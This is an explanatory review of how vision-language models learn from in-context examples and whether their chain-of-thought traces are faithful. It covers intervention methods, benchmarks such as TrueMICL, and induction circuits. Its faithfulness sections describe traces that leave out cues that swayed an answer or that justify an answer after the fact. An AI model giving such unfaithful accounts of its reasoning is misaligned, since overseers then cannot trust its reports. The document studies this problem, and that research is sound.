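# In-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning in multimodal models: what explanations of the process can show

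## What do in-context learning and chain-of-thought mean in a multimodal model, and what would explain them?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of data. Researchers have mostly studied vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Many of these models can do in-context learning, which means that when a user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt, the model carries out the same task on a new image without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Many also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

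Reading the examples in a prompt doesn't show whether the output depended on their images, questions, answers or format. Reading the steps in a chain of thought doesn't show whether they helped produce the answer either. Finding out takes experiments on the model, which are easier to follow with a rough understanding of how the model works.

### From image to answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. To make it accept images, developers usually add a vision encoder, a separately trained network that converts an image into vectors, and a projector, a small network that converts those vectors into the form the language model takes. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write this out. The encoder produces vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ for the image, the projector maps each to $p_i =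 \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, the text supplies its own vectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$, and the language model receives them all as one sequence:

$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_k]$$

The $p_i$ are the visual tokens. In their main experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. The combined model could still caption images, though less well than a fully trained model.

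Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Other models process images differently, which matters when tracing where an image has its effect. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one visual token and also adds image features to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Some models have no vision encoder and feed projected image patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that the early layers of the language model then take over the encoder's work, so findings about early layers may not transfer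 between models with and without an encoder.

The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. At every position it keeps a running vector, the internal state, which each layer updates. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, give the update for LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the language model Vicuna:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $F$ comes from a network that processes each position separately. The term $A$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Attention consists of many heads. For the current position, each head computes a weight $\alpha_p$ for every position $p$ it can draw on, with weights that sum to one, and outputs $\sum_p \alpha_p\, O V h_p^{l-1}$, where $O$ and $V$ are matrices learned in training. After the last layer, the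 model turns the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The chosen token is added to the sequence and the computation runs again, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

Yu and Ananiadou first tested a simple case in text, using 1,000 inputs such as "Dog is brown. Q: What is the color of the dog? A:". In the attention heads that mattered most, the final position put an average attention weight of 0.768 on the word "brown". When the question was about a different animal from the statement, the weight fell below 0.28. They propose that these heads compare the animal in the question with the animal attached to the colour word, and copy the colour if the two match. They found much the same pattern when they replaced the sentence with a photograph, with the visual tokens on the dog serving the same function as the word "brown".

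### What the prompt and the trace look like

A demonstration is one example in the prompt, usually an image $I$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$. The query is the new image and question. A prompt with $n$ demonstrations has the form

$$(I_1, Q_1, A_1), \dots, (I_n, Q_n, A_n), (I, Q) \rightarrow A$$

Suppose a prompt shows a spoon with the question "Label?" and the answer "metal", then a chair with the same question and the answer "wood". If the next image is a photo of a bottle, the answer that continues the pattern is "glass". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to name materials, so the model has to infer this from the demonstrations. The model processes all of this as one long sequence, most of which is images. At Gemma 3's rate of 256 tokens per image, eight demonstrations and a query take up 2,304 visual tokens, while the text takes up only a few dozen if the questions are this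 short.

When the model reasons in writing, a reasoning trace $R$ comes between the query and the answer:

$$(I, Q) \rightarrow R \rightarrow A$$

The trace may be text only. Some models can also call a tool that crops or enlarges part of the image and returns the result as new input, a practice known as thinking with images. Zujing Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, write such a response as

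$$\{(T_0, V_0), (T_1, V_1), \dots, (T_t, V_t), A \mid I, Q\}$$

where each $T$ is a stretch of text and each $V$ is what the tool sent back. The model chooses where to crop, but it does not generate the crop. That makes it possible to swap a crop for another one and leave the text alone.

### Which text is "the reasoning"?

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean at least three different texts. One is the raw trace, the tokens that the model generates before its answer and that are part of its input when it produces the answer. Another is a summary of that trace. A third is an explanation that a user asks for after the model has answered.

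The large American companies show summaries of their hosted models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, customers never see the raw chain of thought of its Claude models, and a different model writes the text they can read. Recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers an optional summary, but its open-weight gpt-oss models produce a raw trace that developers can read, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Google also returns summaries, though Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that some kinds of thought content, including images, may have no text summary. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral provide raw traces, according to a March 2026 survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

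A study of a closed model can establish less when it relies on a summary of the model's reasoning, because the raw trace may have contained something the summary leaves out. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) had to use OpenAI's "detailed summary" for o4-mini, and it prompted Gemini to write its chain of thought into the final answer. Its results for those two models are about these substitute texts.

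An explanation that a user requests after the model has answered is even weaker evidence. The model writes it with the answer already in the input, so the explanation cannot have helped produce that answer. It could still be accurate, but someone would have to check it.

### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one good

Researchers can study these processes in three ways. Input-output tests change part of the prompt and record whether the answer changes. They need no access to the model's internals, so they also work on closed models. Internal methods measure or alter the model's states. Researchers can also use the model's own account, given in a trace or a later explanation.

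What a measurement finds depends a good deal on the method. Krojer and colleagues tried to find, for each visual token, words that describe the corresponding patch of the image. A common method, which converts the token's internal state directly into a word prediction, found a fitting description for 24% of visual tokens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied. The researchers' own method, which compares the state with the states of words in real sentences, found one for 68%. GPT-5 judged the fit, in substantial agreement with human raters. Someone using only the common method might have concluded that most visual tokens have no readable content. Even a readable state may play no part in the model's answer, and measurement alone cannot rule this out.

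The standard terms for assessing a model's own account of how it reached an answer come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They call it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), suspect that training pushes language models towards plausibility because human raters reward explanations that sound right. Fluent explanations can be unfaithful whether or not this conjecture about the cause is correct.

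Accuracy and visual grounding are easy to mistake for faithfulness. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct, and visual grounding is whether a statement or answer rests on what the image shows. The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use "visual faithfulness" to mean visual grounding. They divide a trace into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw inferences, and they check only whether the perception steps match the image. Their examples from the model ThinkLite-VL include false descriptions that end in correct answers and a true description that ends in a wrong one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the same inconsistency in work on text, where "faithful" sometimes means true to the user's input and sometimes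 true to the model's internal process.

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxy measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the usual tests measure a model's self-consistency rather than the faithfulness of its explanations, because they use only the model's outputs. This objection is stronger against a single score presented as the faithfulness of a model than against a narrow claim, such as that a certain mark on the image changed the answer and the trace did not mention it.

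### Three questions about a trace

It is clearer, then, to ask three narrower questions: whether the reasoning trace affects the answer, whether it mentions what influenced the answer, and whether its statements about the image are true.

In an invented example, a photo shows a kitchen counter with a kettle, a blue mug beside it and a red mug by the sink. The question is which mug is closer to the kettle, (A) the blue one or (B) the red one, with an asterisk next to (A). The model writes: "The blue mug is next to the kettle. The red mug is by the sink. So the blue mug is closer." It answers A, which is correct.

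A look at the photo confirms that the trace's visual statements are true. To test whether the trace affects the answer, a researcher stops the model before it answers, swaps "blue" and "red" throughout the trace, and lets it continue. In this example, the model now answers B, so the written text does affect the answer. Next, the researcher restores the original prompt, moves the asterisk to (B), and runs the model from the start many times. It now usually answers B, with a trace about how near the red mug looks. The asterisk was therefore influencing the answer, although it has nothing to do with mugs and the original trace doesn't mention it. Both the asterisk and the trace can affect the answer because the asterisk can shape the text, which can then shape the answer.

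Other combinations are equally possible. If the answer had stayed at A after the colours were swapped, the trace would have been true but would have had no visible effect on the answer. Uppaal and colleagues show this possibility in a diagram where the internal states lead directly to the answer, bypassing the trace, which then justifies the answer after the fact.

Balasubramanian and colleagues judge faithfulness only by whether the trace mentions the cue as a reason for the answer. If a trace mentions the cue and dismisses it, but the answer follows the cue anyway, they count the trace as unfaithful. They object to editing the trace because doing so gives the model text it would not have written, and because it assumes that the answer depends only on the trace, when some hidden internal factor may be driving both. These objections are fair, but their own test covers only the cues that researchers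 know about, so a trace could mention a known cue, such as the asterisk, as a reason and still omit everything else that influenced the answer.

### Why intervene, and what can go wrong

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the input, the trace or an internal state, made to see whether the answer changes. The reason to go to this trouble is that correlations have too many explanations. Suppose traces that mention the kettle tend to end in correct answers. Mentioning the kettle might help, or clear photos might make both the mention and the correct answer more likely. When the researcher decides whether the kettle is mentioned, by editing the trace and keeping the photo the same, the clarity of the photo can no longer account for a difference in answers. Zujing Liu and colleagues put this in the notation of causal inference, for the crops in a trace:

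$$\text{visual effect} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T]$$

The symbol $do(V)$ means that the researchers replaced the crops while keeping the text $T$ fixed. $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect is a change in accuracy. The researchers add in a footnote that they regard this as a diagnostic probe, not as strict causal identification.

The same logic works inside the model. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a language model to avoid a word can backfire, sets out the steps: run the model on two versions of a prompt and record the states, then run one version again with a single layer's state replaced by its counterpart from the other run. As a check, the study also patched nothing and confirmed that the original probabilities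 came back exactly. For images, one could run a model on a photo of a brown dog and a photo of a white dog, and copy the states at the dog's visual tokens from the first run into the second. A common score for the result is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{white}}}{m_{\text{brown}} - m_{\text{white}}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours "brown". A score of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it carried over the whole difference. Scores outside that range occur as well, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the other way.

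A high score shows that the copied states can change the answer in this setting, but the model may also have other ways to produce "brown", and the patch may have transferred more than colour. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls for several results that agree: copying the state restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find it.

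Any intervention may also give the model an input or internal state unlike anything it met in training. Replacing a photo with a grey rectangle removes the visual information, but a drop in accuracy could come from the strangeness of the new input. Using another real photo avoids some of this problem. Internal states are harder to keep natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small geometrical proof that combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them lie on its edge, at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from the centre. A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second produces a state at $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from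 the centre is $\sqrt{2}\,r$. The researchers also tested three popular methods on real networks and found that all three produced states outside the usual range.

An unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If a later layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output doesn't change. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use, and that pathway may produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues construct such cases in synthetic examples, but note that finding unnatural states does not by itself make a published claim wrong. Because an unnatural state could have caused a changed answer, the change needs a comparison, such as a patch of unrelated states or an equally unnatural edit that leaves the relevant information in place.

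## Do models use the images in their examples, or only the text?

The first studies of this question, in 2023 and 2024, concluded that models learned mostly from the text of their demonstrations and hardly used the images. Later studies found tasks where the images clearly matter. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from input-output tests on the demonstrations.

### The early experiments

Shuo Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on answering questions about photos and writing captions. Both model families are open reproductions of Flamingo, an earlier model that accepts images interleaved with text. Performance barely changed when the researchers deleted the images from the demonstrations or replaced them with white rectangles. When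 they instead removed the query image, the one the model had to caption or answer a question about, performance fell by up to 50% on question answering and by nearly 100% on captioning. So the models did use the query image, but seemed to get little from the images in the demonstrations.

Changes to the text lowered performance much more. Replacing the answers with random English words brought it close to zero, and using random questions also caused a large drop. But performance barely fell when an answer was replaced with one to the same question about a different photo. For example, if a demonstration showed three books and asked how many there were, "3" might become "5". The new answer contradicts the image but still shows that the answer should be a number, which seems to have been most of what the models used.

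In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) measured how changing the images or questions in 16 demonstrations affected the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS model. In question answering, removing the demonstration images or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the questions lowered it by 3.5 points, and replacing them with random questions lowered it by 9.5.

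Images mattered more when the demonstrations contained no questions. In classification, where the text of a demonstration is only a one- or two-word label, labels without images gave 0.47 points more than no demonstrations. In captioning, the captions alone added 31 points and the images another 20. This doesn't fit well with the 2023 result that captioning hardly gets worse without demonstration images. Later evidence is closer to the 2023 result. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) found that most of their models performed about as well when the demonstration images were blacked out, and two versions of InstructBLIP even did better on two captioning datasets.

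Chen, Han and colleagues suspected that the architecture limits how much models use the demonstration images. In Flamingo-style models, the layers that bring in visual information let each piece of text draw only on the most recent image, so information from the demonstration images can reach the query text only through the demonstration text. When the researchers masked the demonstration images, the internal states in the last layer stayed about 90% similar to the originals. But they saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which doesn't have this restriction, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

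### Retrieval and the majority vote

Picking demonstrations with images similar to the query image usually improves performance because the images help to select useful text, which the model then uses. For example, a photo of a dinner table retrieves other photos of food, which come with questions and answers about food. With 32 demonstrations, this method raised OpenFlamingo-9B from 43.0% to 46.2% on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. When Chen, Han and colleagues deleted the images from demonstrations they had picked this way, nearly all the results stayed the same.

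Baldassini and colleagues asked whether the model was adding anything to the retrieved answers. They compared it with a simple vote, in which each demonstration $i$ supports its own answer $R_i$ with a weight that grows with its similarity $S_{iq}$ to the query:

$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_R \sum_{i:\,R_i = R} e^{S_{iq}}$$

In classification, this formula did about as well as the model given the same demonstrations. Both did worse when each label appeared equally often in the prompt, as one would expect if the model was in effect counting labels.

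The vote did not match the model in captioning or question answering, where answers are more varied. There the researchers found signs that the model was copying from its demonstrations. It did much better when they chose demonstrations whose answers resembled the correct one. With ordinary retrieval, its output exactly matched the last demonstration's answer in 12% of question-answering cases, excluding yes/no answers. For captions, the figure was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. The model still tended to copy from the most recent demonstrations when the researchers reversed the order so that the least similar one came last.

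### Why ordinary questions hide the problem

A second team led by Shuo Chen pointed out a weakness in these tests in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They ran Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photos. The model scored 78.6% with no demonstrations, 78.7% with four demonstrations stripped of their images, and 79.1% with four complete ones. The query image and question already contain everything needed for the answer. If complete demonstrations add only half a point, removing their images can't lower the score much, even if the model is able to use those images well.

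The researchers rely on a distinction from earlier work on text between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations only need to show which familiar task the user wants, and in what format. In task learning, the model has to work out a new relation between inputs and answers. Captioning and ordinary question answering require only task recognition, so a model that is good at task learning from images could still have produced the 2023 and 2024 results on these tasks without using that skill.

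TrueMICL, the benchmark in the same paper, has 867 examples in seven tasks meant to be unsolvable without the demonstration images. In one task, every image is a clock face and the answer is the product of the two numbers that the hands point to. The model has to connect the clocks with answers such as "24" and "15" to find this rule, because neither reveals it alone. Twenty human participants generally failed the tasks without demonstrations and did better with them. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) applies the same principle to manuals, screenshots and videos. Its prompt specifies the output, but the rule is only in the teaching material.

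The average accuracies on TrueMICL with four randomly chosen demonstrations were:

| Model | No demonstrations | Demonstration text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Idefics3 | 26.0% | 29.1% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.6% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that current models tend to neglect the images and imitate the text. That seems too strong for Qwen2-VL, which gained almost 37 points from the images. Its gains varied by task. The images raised its accuracy from 38% to 96% on a task about palindromic numbers, but only from 28% to 31% on the clock task. One task does not meet the benchmark's own requirement, since Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the Sudoku items with no demonstrations.

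### Rebalancing attention

If models attend too little to the demonstration images, raising that attention might help. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this with a method called DARA. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, DARA multiplies the score $S_{ij}$ between positions $i$ and $j$ by a learned factor whenever $j$ is a visual token:

$$S'_{ij} = f_j\, S_{ij}$$

All tokens of an image share one factor in each head. With five images and 32 heads in the first layer, there are 160 factors to train, and the rest of the model stays fixed. In Qwen2-VL, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 28% to 46.7%, and accuracy on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0%. The other two models gained 7 and 8 points.

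These gains do not come purely from in-context learning, because the researchers trained the factors on 30 extra examples of each task. Factors trained on one task still usually helped on the others, by at most 4.7 points. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that DARA did not raise the average accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which was 62.3% on 11 tasks both with and without it.

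### A hint in the question

Shabtay and colleagues also found that TrueMICL's questions reveal part of the rule. One asks for "the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number", which indicates what to look at and what kind of rule to expect. On two of the tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.3% with such questions and 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the demonstrations and answer the final query.

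The same model reached 99.8% when the researchers gave it the demonstrations as text or had it transcribe the images first. It could therefore recognize what was in the images and infer the rule, but often failed to do both together. Such gaps are common. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average difference of 20 points between text and image versions of the same tasks across six open models.

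Does this mean that Qwen3-VL-8B wasn't using the images? Another of Shabtay and colleagues' tests suggests otherwise. They kept the generic instruction and corrupted four demonstrations in different ways, on five TrueMICL tasks:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% |
| Images shuffled among the demonstrations | 36.1% |
| Answers shuffled among the demonstrations | 35.7% |
| None | 32.4% |
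| Demonstrations of a different rule | 16.4% |

Shuffling keeps every image and every answer in the prompt and breaks only the link between them. It removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of the demonstrations. A model that took only the answer format from the text would have done just as well after shuffling. In the last row, the model did worse with the wrong rule than with no examples, presumably because it tried to apply that rule.

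### The three-legged peacock

The strongest evidence that demonstrations can do more than supply a format comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Kun Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, a model often answers "2". It may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from what it has learned about birds. To find out which, the researchers gave the model demonstrations showing other animals, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, with correct answers. If the model then answers "3" for the peacock, it could already count the legs.

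They describe the model as choosing among ways of answering, $s$:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_s p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

Here $D$ stands for the demonstrations and $s$ for a way of answering. One way is to recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs, and another is to count the legs in the picture. On this view, demonstrations change the second factor, the weight on each way of answering. They should help most where the two ways give different answers, and should not help if the model can't count.

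To test this, the researchers built 1,160 images for five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. They used Google's Gemini to change the relevant property in 510 of the images, for example by making a stop sign diamond-shaped. The usual answer was correct for the other 650, but Gemini generated or redrew these too, so that an artificial look would not distinguish the edited images. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept an image only if both gave that answer.

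Each set of 16 demonstrations was also balanced, with every possible answer appearing about equally often and, where possible, a mix of ordinary and edited images. A model therefore could not gain by repeating the most common answer, the shortcut that Baldassini and colleagues had found in classification.

For Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The smaller room for improvement on ordinary images doesn't explain the difference, because the 32-billion model started at 86.9% on them and got worse despite having 13 points left to gain. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on edited images.

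In leg counting, Qwen3-VL 32B gave the right number for 4.2% of the edited animals without demonstrations and 35.8% with 16, while Gemma-4 31B went from 21.3% to 70.1%. A misleading sentence before the question, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy without demonstrations but did not reduce the gain from adding them. But on animals with the normal number of legs, demonstrations lowered the accuracy of both large Qwen3-VL models by 6 to 7 points. The demonstrations may have made the models more likely to give unusual counts in general, in addition to making them rely more on the image.

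Of the five tasks, the one about which way an object faces provides weaker evidence, because every edited image shows the object facing up or down and no ordinary image does. The researchers say that this task can't separate a general difficulty with rare orientations from expectations about particular objects.

### Other model families

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four more families, with ordinary and edited images pooled. They report that all five improved with 16 demonstrations:

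| Model | Reported overall gain | Range of gains on single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 3.0 to 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | −1.2 to 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 6.5 to 44.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 0.6 to 6.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 11.5 | −0.8 to 34.4 |

The rows for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL gained at most 4.4 points on any task, so its overall average gain can't be 15.5 points. InternVL3.5 has the same problem. Weighting the single-task results by the number of images gives overall gains of only about 2 and 3 points for these two models. The paper's evidence is therefore good for Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but much weaker for the other two.

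### Did the demonstration images cause the gain?

A model can infer from the text alone that leg counts in this test are strange, because the prompt includes 16 animals with answers spread evenly from 1 to 5. To test whether the text explained the gain, Wang and colleagues kept it and replaced the demonstration images with blank ones. Qwen3-VL 32B then scored 28.4% on counting, compared with 54.4% with the real images and 32.1% with no demonstrations. Its scores on colours and shapes also fell below those with no demonstrations. The text alone clearly didn't produce the gain. But the model could learn from blank images with varying answers that the picture is irrelevant, so this comparison may exaggerate what the real images contributed.

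Among other demonstrations of the same length, those that involved counting helped more than those that showed animals. Examples of counting simple shapes raised accuracy at counting animal legs to 43.5%, about half of the full gain, while examples that asked for the colour of animals raised it to only 34.6%.

The researchers also shuffled the answers among the demonstrations in a version of the tasks that uses simple drawings. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter version hardly changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. They take this as a sign that small models barely use the content of demonstrations. But in these tasks the question fully specifies the task ("How many circles are there?"), so a model should ignore wrong examples. The result shows that examples affect the large model more, which helps only when they are correct.

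In two further tests, the researchers examined how the models process the query image internally. They used LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, to find visual tokens that stood for the expected answer (read as "peacock") and visual tokens that stood for the visible evidence (read as "leg"). With 16 demonstrations, attention to the answer tokens was lower and attention to the evidence tokens was higher in all four models examined, two each from Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4.

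Attention alone doesn't show what caused an answer, so the researchers also hid tokens from the model. With no demonstrations in the prompt, hiding the "peacock" tokens raised Qwen3-VL 32B's counting score from 32.1% to 46.3%, while hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. The pattern held on all five tasks for both Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma-4 31B. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, hiding the "leg" tokens lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 54.4% to 24.3%.

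These tests are good evidence that the expected-answer tokens cause some of the errors, and that the model needs the visible evidence to benefit from demonstrations. They don't establish that demonstrations work by suppressing the expected-answer tokens. They also provide little evidence about how information travels from the demonstration images to the query, because a test on the query image's tokens can't show this.

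### Where demonstrations stop helping

If demonstrations only shift a model towards a skill it already has, they should fail when the skill is missing. Wang and colleagues found that the gains on edited animals were smaller for those with four or five legs, which are harder to count. They then tested 450 images that each contained 8 to 16 simple shapes. No learned expectation interferes with counting shapes, but models are poor at counting this many objects. Demonstrations helped for some numbers and not others, and for 10 and 15 shapes accuracy fell below the level without demonstrations, so sixteen examples didn't teach the models to count.

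### Why the studies disagree

Task design accounts for much of the disagreement. The early studies mostly used tasks where even complete demonstrations helped little, though Baldassini and colleagues did find that images mattered in classification, the one kind of task where the text carried almost no information. In the tasks used by Chen, Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, demonstrations help far more, and removing or blanking their images greatly reduces performance. The two sets of studies also concern different abilities. The peacock test measures whether examples can get a model to use a skill it already has, such as counting, on a question that states the task. The clock test measures whether a model can discover an unstated rule from images, which models still do poorly.

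Model size also matters, but it is not the only factor. Within Qwen3-VL, the larger models gained more on edited images. But Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30 points when Shabtay and colleagues shuffled its demonstrations, so even a fairly small model can depend heavily on the link between image and answer when the task requires it. The largest models also don't reliably find the rule. With the generic instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.1% on five TrueMICL tasks but 36.1% on the clocks, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 75.7% and 31.0%.

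The effect of a model's date is harder to isolate, because newer models also differ in architecture and training data. The best evidence that training data matters most comes from an experiment that held the model fixed. Shabtay and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 23,578 puzzles in which only the pairing of images and answers reveals the rule. The puzzles used polygons, grids and similar drawings but no clocks, yet accuracy on the clock task rose from 12.8% to 62.8%. When the training prompts also stated the rule, the average gain on TrueMICL with four demonstrations was 12 points instead of 22.

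They then repeated part of the original training of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model from 2023, with the puzzles mixed in. Its accuracy on TrueMICL rose from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding the same amount of ordinary conversation about multiple images raised it only to 21.5%. So at least part of the weakness in older models came from a lack of training examples that made them learn from demonstration images.

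## What happens inside the model when it learns from multimodal examples?

On TrueMICL, shuffling the answers among the demonstrations removes most of the demonstrations' benefit, so at least some models use the link between each image and its answer. Two studies from 2026 examine how models process that link. One trains models small enough to inspect one attention head at a time, and the other tracks attention through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3. Both build on an explanation that researchers first developed for text.

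### The induction circuit

An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that finds an earlier item matching the current one and copies the label that followed it. The simplest version, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe for text models, is a pair of heads in different layers. Suppose a model receives this sequence of items and made-up labels:

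| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | zebra | foo | teapot | bar | zebra |

The pattern continues with "foo". In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies information from it. The state at position 2 then contains both "foo" and information about the preceding zebra, and the state at position 4 contains "bar" and information about the preceding teapot.

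In a later layer, a matching head, usually called the induction head, works at position 5. It turns the state there into a vector $q$ that stands for "zebra", and turns the state at each position $p$ into a vector $k_p$ that stands for the item that came before. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weights are

$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_p}}{\sum_{r=1}^{5} e^{q \cdot k_r}}$$

If $q \cdot k_p$ is 4 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else, position 2 gets 93% of the attention. The head then passes on the content of position 2, which makes "foo" the most likely next token. The circuit doesn't use the meanings of "zebra" and "foo", so it also works for labels the model has never encountered. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

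Two photos of zebras are never identical, so a multimodal induction head would have to match items approximately. Olsson and colleagues propose that large text models contain "fuzzy" induction heads that match this way, and that these might account for most in-context learning. They support this in small models by disabling the heads, but their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, tested a related idea on larger text models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, which had to classify sentences as "foo" or "bar" after four demonstrations. In each model they found six heads that favour "foo" and six that favour "bar". These heads pass on information that identifies the label, and their attention weights depend on how well the query matches each demonstration. Disabling the six heads that favoured the correct label lowered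 average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Disabling the six that favoured the wrong label raised it, for example from 86.0% to 99.3% in Llama when the correct answer was "foo". With two possible answers, 24.4% accuracy means that the model mostly chose the wrong label. The experiment therefore shows that the heads strongly affect the balance between the labels, but not that the model needs them to match items.

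### A two-layer model with two kinds of input

To see whether such a circuit can work across modalities, Yiran Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on synthetic data. Their "images" and "text" are both lists of random numbers. Each class has a central vector, and the items in the class are noisy copies of it. A prompt contains eight examples, each consisting of an item $x$ from the first modality, an item $x'$ from the second and a label $\ell$ that they share:

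$$x_1, x'_1, \ell_1, \dots, x_8, x'_8, \ell_8, x_q, x'_q \rightarrow \ell_q$$

A model could produce the right label either by recalling the label it memorised for that class during training or by copying the label from the prompt. The researchers measured memorisation by giving the model familiar classes and leaving the query's class out of the examples. They measured in-context learning with novel classes, which the model could not have memorised, and with familiar classes whose labels had been swapped, so that the memorised label was wrong.

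Huang and colleagues first trained the model on the first modality alone, with 8,192 classes. Earlier work had shown that having many classes favours in-context learning because memorising them all becomes inefficient. They then added the second modality through a projector and continued training on both. At this stage, 256 classes were enough for about 97% accuracy on the in-context tests. They conclude that the first stage builds the copying circuit, and the second only has to translate new items into a form the circuit can use. When they used real photos from the Mini-ImageNet dataset as the second modality, the model reached about 58% accuracy with as few as 16 classes.

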